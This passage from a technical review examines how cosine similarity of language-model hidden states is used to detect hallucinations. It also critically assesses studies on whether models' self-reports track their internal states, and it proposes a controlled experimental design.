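A low score means the answers agree, and a high score suggests hallucination. Chen and colleagues also clipped extreme activations while the model generated the answers, which improved detection slightly.

#### How EigenScore differs from the mean cosine

Step 3 removes very little of the shared direction, because it doesn't subtract the average over the answers. But the shared direction affects EigenScore much less than it affects the mean cosine. For example, if we omit step 3 for simplicity, ten perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a mean cosine and an EigenScore of 0. Adding to each of them the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to all ten, raises the mean cosine to 0.9 but EigenScore only to 0.45, because this changes just one of the ten eigenvalues.

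If we halve the part of each vector that the others don't share, the mean cosine rises only from 0.90 to 0.97, while EigenScore falls from 0.45 to −0.79. EigenScore therefore responds mainly to how far apart the answers' vectors are, even when they all point in nearly the same direction. Unlike cosine similarity, it also depends on the vectors' length, and rises by about 1.4 when every hidden state is doubled in length.

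#### The first results

Chen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows their results for LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model, on four sets of questions. Lexical similarity, the average overlap in wording between the sampled answers, also measures agreement but doesn't use hidden states.

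| Questions | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

EigenScore did best on three of the four datasets. Most answers in TriviaQA are only a word or two long, and comparing hidden states there had no advantage over comparing the words. Hidden states from the middle layers worked better than those from the first or last layers.

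#### Later comparisons

Much of this success may depend on how researchers decide which answers are correct. Chen and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer, by either overlap in wording or similarity of sentence embeddings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge correctness, and repeated the evaluation with two newer models on three sets of questions. In the table, semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.

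| Method | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore was the best of these three methods in both models when word overlap was the standard. When the judge was the standard, it fell clearly behind semantic entropy, which also measures agreement but uses the meaning of the answers. EigenScore rose to 0.747 in Llama and 0.694 in Mistral when the models were given five example answers beforehand, but it was still below semantic entropy.

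The judge is probably the better standard. On 200 answers that people had also checked, its agreement with the human judgments was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for word overlap. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller in a random sample.

Answer length could explain part of EigenScore's original advantage. A long answer overlaps less with a short reference, so scoring by word overlap tends to mark it wrong even when it is right. Long answers can also differ more from one another. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of answer length could rival the more complex detectors. The problem may also affect newer work such as *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which uses EigenScore as a baseline and still judges answers by word overlap.

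EigenScore did even worse in a comparison in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its average AUROC over seven models was 0.48 in mathematics, 0.52 in both reasoning and general knowledge, and 0.59 in reading comprehension. The models worked through each question step by step, and some solutions ran to thousands of tokens. EigenScore may have done poorly because the last token of a long solution carries little information about the whole solution. The method may still work for the short answers it was designed for.

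### Change from layer to layer

Sampling ten answers is slow, so other researchers look for signs of error in a single answer. They also use cosine similarity, but between the answer's hidden states at different layers.

#### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues average the hidden states of an answer's tokens into one vector per layer. They then measure the distance and angle between the vectors of neighbouring layers. To make answers comparable, they divide each distance by the distance between the first and last vectors, and each angle by the angle between them.

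In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had larger relative distances and smaller relative angles than incorrect ones. Smaller angles mean higher cosine similarity, so neighbouring layers were more similar for correct answers, at least relative to the total change in direction. One version of the score, CoE-R, adds the relative distances and subtracts the relative angles. Another, CoE-C, treats each distance and angle as the length and direction of an arrow and measures the length of the average arrow.

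CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75 in mathematics and 0.64 to 0.65 in the other three domains. The best rival method reached 0.66 in mathematics and 0.55 to 0.59 elsewhere. The distributions for individual correct and incorrect answers must overlap, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues say they don't. Without overlap, the AUROC would be 1, but for Qwen2-7B it was between 0.62 and 0.77.

The angle doesn't relate to correctness in the same way across models either. On mathematics problems in Qwen1.5-7B, the distances alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, but CoE-R gave 0.38, which is worse than guessing, so subtracting the angles must have pushed the score in the wrong direction. Averaging over tokens also makes the result sensitive to answer length, as it does for mean-pooled cosines. Comparing correct and incorrect answers of the same length would show how much length matters.

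#### Similarity to the final layer

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, computed the cosine similarity between each generated token's hidden state at every layer and the one at the final layer. They observed that this similarity was steady early on and then rose quickly when the model was confident, but fluctuated more and rose slowly when the model was uncertain.

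Their method finds the layer where the curve bends most sharply and calculates two scores. The stability score is one minus the variance of the similarities up to the bend. The convergence score is the average rise per layer after it. Because the similarity of the final layer to itself is always 1, the second score simplifies to

convergence = (1 − similarity at the bend) / (number of layers after the bend)

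This formula can give lower confidence scores to tokens that converge early. If the bend comes ten layers before the end, a token with a similarity of 0.9 at that point is already close to its final direction but scores 0.01, while a token with a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.06.

The method averages the two scores for each token, then combines these averages across tokens using attention weights. Over six models and four sets of questions, its AUROC averaged 0.71, and it beat all the rival methods in every case. But the stability score alone averaged only 0.53 and the convergence score 0.55. Two nearly uninformative scores can sometimes add up to an informative one if each cancels noise in the other, but such a large gain needs an explanation. Bu and colleagues describe the two scores as complementary and individually effective, which their figures hardly support. They also judge correctness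 partly by word overlap, so a better standard may change the results.

### One threshold, several causes

The table compares the signs. Its last row uses angles relative to the total change across the layers, and Qwen1.5-7B is an exception to that row.

| Comparison | Vectors | Which has higher similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered or shuffled text | all tokens in one text | shuffled text |
| Progress or a loop | successive steps of one generation | the loop |
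| Answers that agree or differ | one vector per answer | answers that agree |
| Correct or incorrect answer | neighbouring layers of one answer | usually the correct answer |

The rule that high similarity means coherent text therefore fails in the first two cases, and the opposite rule fails in the third. A threshold can be useful only for one kind of comparison, after calibration on the same model, layer and type of task. It could, for example, flag questions on which a model's answers disagree for a person to check. With an AUROC near 0.7, the similarity score would still rank the wrong answer as safer in about three of every ten pairs of one wrong and one correct answer.

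Even with the right vectors, ten answers may be similar because they are all correct, all make the same mistake, or are all refusals. Ten answers stuck in the same loop would also be similar. Chen and colleagues introduced clipping partly to reduce the problem of repeated mistakes.

Measuring similarity both within and between answers helps distinguish short loops from agreement. Both similarities should be unusually high if the answers share a short loop, but only the similarity between answers should be if they agree and each one moves forward. For longer loops, searching the text for repeated phrases or comparing hidden states at fixed gaps works better. The phrase search would also catch a long self-description that has become a loop.

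To test whether similarity depends on the question, a researcher can compare answers to the same question with answers to different questions, using the same template and matching the answers by length. If answers to different questions are just as similar, the similarity probably comes from the format.

These comparisons cannot distinguish a correct solution from a stable mistake, because the hidden states may be equally steady in both cases. Distinguishing them requires checking the result itself. In the code-repair experiment, running the program's tests would show whether the model has finished or is stuck. For factual questions, the model's answer could be compared with an independently verified one.

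## Does similarity track what a model says about its own processing?

Two studies connect cosine similarity with self-reports (texts in which a model describes its own state or processing), but neither tests whether a self-report changes when the mean pairwise cosine similarity of the model's hidden states changes. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare the hidden states of the same word in two contexts, but relates the vocabulary of self-reports to a different measure. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) computes cosine similarity from the wording of the reports, not from hidden states.

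### One word in two contexts

Dadfar used two prompts to have Llama 3.1 8B write the word "glint" in different contexts. The self-examination prompt asked the model to examine its own processing and report any glints, which the prompt defined as moments of recognition or activation. The scene prompt asked for a description of sunrise over a lake, including how light glints off the water. The model wrote ten texts for each prompt. The table compares the last-layer hidden states at every "glint".

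| Pairs of "glint" | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Both from self-examination | 0.96 |
| Both from the lake scene | 0.97 |
| One from each | 0.53 |

Dadfar concludes that the model processes the same word through different pathways when it examines itself. The two groups are clearly separate, but the prompts differ in topic and in the meaning of the word, as well as in self-reference. In the self-examination prompt "glints" is a noun for a mental event, and in the scene prompt it is a verb about light. The next word probably differs too, since light glints "off" or "on" water, while the noun might be followed by "of", as in "glints of recognition". Final-layer hidden states tend to group by next token, so this difference alone could separate the two groups. The ten texts in each group also answer the same prompt, so they may share much of their wording, which would raise the similarity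 within the group.

The missing comparison is between two unrelated contexts that don't involve the model. The word could describe light on a lake in one set of texts and mischief in a character's eye in the other. If the similarity between those sets were also about 0.53, self-reference wouldn't be needed to explain the result. This is plausible because Ethayarajh found that a word's hidden states in different contexts become less similar in the upper layers.

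#### The direction between the two groups

Dadfar subtracted the average scene vector from the average self-examination vector and treated the result as an "introspection direction". On 40 new prompts that didn't contain "glint", the introspective and ordinary prompts differed along this direction by 4.27 standard deviations. For example, one introspective prompt asked what happens inside the model when it processes the question "What are you?", and an ordinary one asked what happens when water freezes.

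Only one ordinary prompt, about the architecture of computer processors, scored in the range where the groups overlapped. Dadfar attributes its high score to frequent use of the word "processing". This suggests that the direction responds at least partly to the topic of computation, even when the text isn't about the model.

Adding the introspection direction to the hidden states at an early layer made the model use more introspective words. In Llama 3.1 70B, their density rose from 13.8 to 16.6 per 1,000 characters under a neutral prompt, and from 10.5 to 13.6 under a prompt that denied that the model had any inner life. (The paper describes extracting only one direction, but Dadfar must have extracted a separate one for the 70B model, because its hidden states have twice as many coordinates as the 8B model's.) In the 8B model, random directions didn't produce the same first-person language.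 The introspection direction added almost no introspective words to recipes or code.

The direction therefore has a fairly specific effect on how the model writes about itself. But we expect adding a direction for any topic to make the model use more of that topic's vocabulary, whether or not the words describe the model's state accurately. Switching between the neutral and denying prompts also changed the density more than steering did, by 1.17 standard deviations compared with 0.59.

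### Words and the lengths of hidden states

To test whether a model's words about its processing describe its internal state, Dadfar asked Llama 3.1 70B to write 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing, called "pulls", in a single response, inventing vocabulary for whatever it found. Over 50 runs, the number of words like "loop", "recursive" and "circular" had a correlation of 0.44 (p = 0.002) with lag-1 autocorrelation.

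Dadfar's measure is the correlation between the length of the hidden state vector at one token and its length at the previous token, at layer 5 of 80. It doesn't use the vectors' direction, so it isn't a form of cosine similarity. Dadfar describes successive vectors as more self-similar, but the measure can only show that their lengths are correlated.

Lag-1 autocorrelation is also a poor measure of looping. A sequence of lengths that alternates between 1 and 3 is a perfect loop but has an autocorrelation of −1, while one that rises steadily from 1 to 100 never repeats but has an autocorrelation of 1. A higher value means that length changes more smoothly from token to token, which is not an obvious meaning of "loop".

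#### The comparison with descriptive text

Dadfar then collected 25 descriptive texts about things that loop, such as roller coasters, knitting and highway interchanges. These texts had 39 loop-related words on average, compared with 4.4 in the self-examination runs, but the correlation between the number of these words and autocorrelation was only 0.05. Dadfar found a significant correlation in self-examination but none in description, and takes this as evidence that the correspondence is specific to self-reference.

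That inference requires a direct test of the difference. Fisher's method transforms each correlation r and divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

For "loop", the transformed values are 0.472 and 0.050 and the standard error is 0.258, so z is 1.6 (p ≈ 0.10). A z beyond about ±2 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The table applies the same test to the other pairs for which the paper gives both correlations. The last three pairs come from Qwen 2.5 32B, measured at layer 8.

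| Words | Measure of hidden-state length | Self-examination | Description | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loop" (Llama) | lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| "surge" (Llama) | maximum | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.9 |
| "mirror" (Qwen) | slow oscillation | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.2 |
| "expand" (Qwen) | slow oscillation | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.1 |
| "resonance" (Qwen) | maximum | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.7 |

The evidence for "loop" is too weak to establish a difference between the two kinds of text. With 25 descriptive runs, a true correlation of 0.44 would fail to reach significance about 40% of the time. The results for "mirror" and "expand" are much stronger. In self-examination, the rank correlation for "mirror" is still 0.57, but for "expand" it drops to 0.30, which suggests that a few extreme runs account for much of the "expand" correlation. All these z-values may be somewhat too large, because the 25 descriptive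 texts for each group of words cover only five topics.

#### Other explanations for the correlations

Dadfar also tested ten control words, including "the", "and" and "question". For "pull", the correlation with autocorrelation was 0.40, almost as high as for "loop". Dadfar replies that "pull" is part of the method and tracks the dynamics of the output by design. But "loop" could also be tracking the dynamics of the output. Runs with many short, similarly worded steps may use both words more often, and the regular punctuation and line breaks in those runs could affect the lengths of the hidden states.

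Text length could also explain the correlation, because the word counts are totals and the runs varied from about 3,000 to 30,000 tokens. Dadfar argues against correcting for length, saying that deeper self-examination produces more text. Dadfar also notes that the descriptive texts were longer and contained more loop-related words, yet showed no correlation.

This second argument doesn't work, because a correlation depends on how much runs differ and not on their average. If the descriptive texts were all about equally long, length couldn't produce a correlation among them, even if it produced one among the self-examination runs. The control words are better evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. A longer text should contain more of all of them, yet none except "pull" had a correlation of 0.32 or more with autocorrelation. Dadfar corrected for length in the descriptive texts about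 surges, and the correlation only fell from 0.60 to 0.58. The same correction for "loop" in the self-examination runs would show whether length explains the correlation there.

The "surge" result shows how words and hidden states can correlate without self-monitoring. The hidden states had an average maximum length of 3.04 in descriptions of electrical surges and 2.59 in descriptions of crowds. The subject of the text influenced both its vocabulary and its hidden states. Dadfar accepts that this correlation isn't specific to introspection, but the other correlations could also come from differences in content between self-examination runs.

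Dadfar's correction for multiple comparisons covers nine pairs, all significant, and leaves out pairs that failed, such as "pulse" with slow oscillation. Llama's five word groups and six measures allow 30 pairs, and a strict correction for all 30 would raise the p-value for "loop" from 0.002 to 0.06. Dadfar replies that the word groups came from earlier experiments on other models and that the pairings followed the words' meanings. But the examples given from those experiments don't include "mirror" or "expand", which gave the strongest results.

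In 70 pairs of runs, one steered with the added direction and one not, the change in the number of words like "shimmer" also had a correlation of 0.36 with the change in how much the hidden states' lengths varied. Dadfar lists this correlation among those that vanish in descriptive text, but doesn't report its value there.

Dadfar accepts that a process without awareness could produce accurate reports, and doesn't claim that the models know what they are doing. Comparing whole runs can't even establish that the words and the states occur at the same time. A run could have high autocorrelation in its first half and use "loop" only in its second half. The paper leaves comparisons within runs to future work.

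### Agreement between models' adjectives

Berg and colleagues asked whether different models describe themselves similarly. They gave seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models a prompt telling them to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state, and feed their output back into their input. They then asked each model to describe its current state in exactly five adjectives. In the control conditions, the models wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness, or received no prompt before the request for adjectives. To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model to turn each set of adjectives into a single vector.

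| Condition | Mean cosine similarity | Pairs | Responses implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on focus | 0.657 | 9,591 | 139 |
| Roman history | 0.628 | 8,646 | 132 |
| Ideas about consciousness | 0.587 | 10,731 | 147 |
| No earlier prompt | 0.603 | 12,720 | 160 |

The last column follows from the number of pairs. Seven models with 20 responses each should give 140 in every condition.

These vectors represent the models' written output, not their hidden states. Berg and colleagues argue that independently trained models would normally give different descriptions, and that the agreement may point to a shared state that they settle into. A simpler explanation is that the models repeated the prompt. One Gemini 2.5 Flash sample was "focused", "present", "recursive", "self-referential" and "disciplined", and all of these except "recursive" are close to words in the prompt. Similarly, "informative"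 and "historical" appear in several answers to the history prompt.

The test treats the pairs as independent and gives a t-value of 15.8 for the difference from the history condition. If the cosines of pairs that share a response had a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier example, the t-value would fall to about 1.9. The differences from the other two conditions would probably still be significant.

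In about 14% of all pairs, both responses come from the same model, so these pairs can't show agreement between models. If their mean cosine were 0.2 higher in the self-referential condition than in the history condition, this alone would raise the overall mean by 0.027, close to the observed difference of 0.029. A fairer test would compare only responses from different models and resample whole models, though seven models from three families are a small sample.

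In another experiment, Berg and colleagues changed internal features of Llama 3.3 70B that seem to represent deception and roleplay. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. This is evidence that the features affect the claims and that the claims aren't ordinary roleplay. But it doesn't identify a state that the claims describe correctly, and the experiment didn't measure similarity.

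### When a report depends on the state

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The description must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the description.
- The influence must be internal, and not come from the model reading its own earlier output.
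- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely turn the state directly into words.

A correlation between word counts and hidden-state lengths is at most evidence that a model describes its processing accurately. It doesn't show that the hidden states cause the description, since a model that has already written "loop" many times can continue the theme based on its earlier text.

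#### Concept injection

Lindsey tested the causal condition by changing the hidden states of Claude models. To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the hidden state after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector at one layer while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly.

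At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so a general bias towards agreement doesn't explain the result.

Lindsey's experiments are much better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenter controls when the hidden state changes while the input text stays the same. But they support only the model's reports that it detected a concept and which concept it was. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented the other details in its answers, such as claims that a thought felt intense or out of place. He also says that the experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth condition, and that the setting is unlike ordinary use.

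*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but questions how they do it. They may represent their own states, or they may only be sensitive to irregularity and report that. The paper also summarises an argument by Lederman and Mahowald (2026) that models notice something is wrong but don't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word. A model's report that something is unusual therefore wouldn't show that it can tell high similarity from low.

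A model may contain information that its answers don't show. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model's most likely answer remained "no" whether or not an injection had been made into earlier text, but its intermediate layers carried a signal of the injection. A test of only the final answer could therefore miss that signal.

#### Tracing the report through attention heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task with exact answers. They listed ten labelled tokens in a prompt and added a concept vector at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the changed position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as evidence.

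| Model | Correct position after injection | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions, and accuracy varied widely among them. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a position in 87% of runs without an injection. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so accuracy for ordinary concepts would be lower. Random vectors of the same size gave below-chance accuracy, which suggests that the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the models' success.

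The hidden states at the end of the prompt grouped by injected position, starting at a particular layer in each model. The prompts had identical text, unlike those behind the two groups of "glint", so only the injection can explain the grouping. The groups could still reflect the answer the model is about to give, so Zou and colleagues intervened on the attention heads that seemed to produce the answer.

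They found 32 "gate" heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that influence which position it names. When the gate heads received their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs in runs with an injection suppressed the reports. According to Zou and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar two-stage process using a different method.

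These experiments show that changing a hidden state can affect what a model reports about that state's position. They don't show that a model can report geometric properties of its normal hidden states, such as their mean pairwise cosine similarity.

### Ratings of ordinary states

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity as they arise in ordinary conversation, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each of these states they built a probe, which is a direction that separates hidden states produced under opposite instructions, such as acting happy and acting sad. A hidden state's position along this direction gives its score. They also asked the models to rate each state from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 conversations.

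The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores taken before the question. When a score was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher on average, depending on the state. For scores taken at the start of the answer, the range was 0.09 to 0.33.

Asking the question also changed the state, shifting the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from those at the start of a normal reply. A question that didn't mention feelings, about the length of the previous response, had an equally large effect. A model's answer may therefore reflect a state that the question helped to create.

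Steering showed that the ratings depend on the hidden states. Pushing the hidden states along a probe moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average effect was between 0.9 and 2.1 points. But in a check on two small models, only four of the eight effects were larger than those of all 20 random directions.

The ratings weren't specific to the state in question either. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and choosing among the four probes at random would give 8. A more sensitive test did find that ratings were more strongly associated with their own probes than chance would predict (p = 0.013). The model's ratings of its own state were also associated with its ratings of the user, almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant". Martorell and Bianchi found no increase in specificity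 in larger models.

Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a separate internal state. Even so, their results show that steering alone is not a sufficient test, because a report can depend on a hidden state and still be a poor measure of it.

### Designing a sound test

To test whether a model's reports of "looping" or "sameness" track the mean pairwise cosine similarity of its hidden states, a researcher needs to separate the effect of that similarity from the effects of the topic, the wording and the act of asking.

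#### Matched topics

The model should write about its own processing, the processing of another system, and at least two unrelated subjects, with the same instructions and format throughout. A text about how a search engine handles a question, for example, could use much the same vocabulary as a self-report. If the researcher compares a particular word across texts, its meaning and the words around it should also match. The similarity between the texts on unrelated subjects then gives a baseline for the similarity between self-reports and other texts.

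#### A text baseline

The texts themselves may explain any relationship between hidden states and reports. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compare hidden-state similarity with four measures of text similarity:

- the cosine similarity of vectors from a separate embedding model;
- Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both texts;
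- SequenceMatcher, which looks for matching stretches of characters;
- TF-IDF similarity, which compares word counts but gives rare words more weight.

"A glint of light" and "a glint of recognition" share three of five distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. A text embedding model can also match phrases with similar meanings but different words. Kwon and colleagues used both measures as baselines for predicting which prompts would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.89 for hidden-state similarity and 0.67 for text embeddings. They measured similarity and behaviour on separate sets of questions and describe the results as correlational.

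Similar text doesn't always produce similar directions inside a model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared a direction for self-reported risk-taking with one built from the questionnaire items used for scoring. The closest pair of source texts had an embedding similarity of 0.72, but the two directions had an alignment of at most 0.036. Researchers therefore have to measure both kinds of similarity and test whether hidden states predict a model's self-report better than the text alone does.

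A second model can provide another baseline. If Qwen reads Llama's self-reports and Qwen's hidden states show the same relationship with the word "loop", the relationship probably comes from the text, because a text that Llama wrote can't be a report on Qwen's state.

#### Timing within a run

A self-report should come after the state it describes, so the researcher can compute the mean pairwise similarity in the 100 tokens before each use of "loop" and compare it with other stretches of the same run. Those stretches should match in position and format and contain no earlier uses of the word. To estimate how often such a difference arises by chance, the researcher can shift the positions of the word along the run many times and repeat the comparison each time.

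Researchers who ask the model a direct question should take the measurement from before the question, because asking can change the state. They also need to prevent the model from inferring the answer from its earlier output. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this by comparing reports made immediately after an intervention with reports made after a task. In one version of the delayed test, it removes the task and the model's output from the context before asking for the report.

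#### Intervention

The decisive step is to change the similarity while keeping the text fixed. If hidden states of length 1 have a mean cosine of 0.4, adding the same vector of length 1, perpendicular to all of them, to each state raises the mean to 0.7. Adding a different vector of length 1 to each state lowers the mean to 0.2 if the added vectors are perpendicular to one another and to all the original states. Both changes are the same size at every position.

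The model could then choose between "more alike than usual", "more varied than usual" and "no change", with the options in shuffled order. Scoring only the first token of the answer would prevent the model from basing its answer on what it had already written. The researcher should repeat the test with several sets of vectors and check that the change in similarity persists into later layers. The same interventions should have less effect on answers about another system or about an unrelated property, such as text length.

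For the correlational part of the test, the researcher should choose the words and measures in advance and treat each run as one observation. Detecting a difference between correlations of 0.44 and 0.05 with 80% power would take about 91 runs per condition. For the intervention, the model's answers should differ depending on whether similarity rises or falls. If they are the same in both cases, they may reflect a disturbance, but they don't track similarity.
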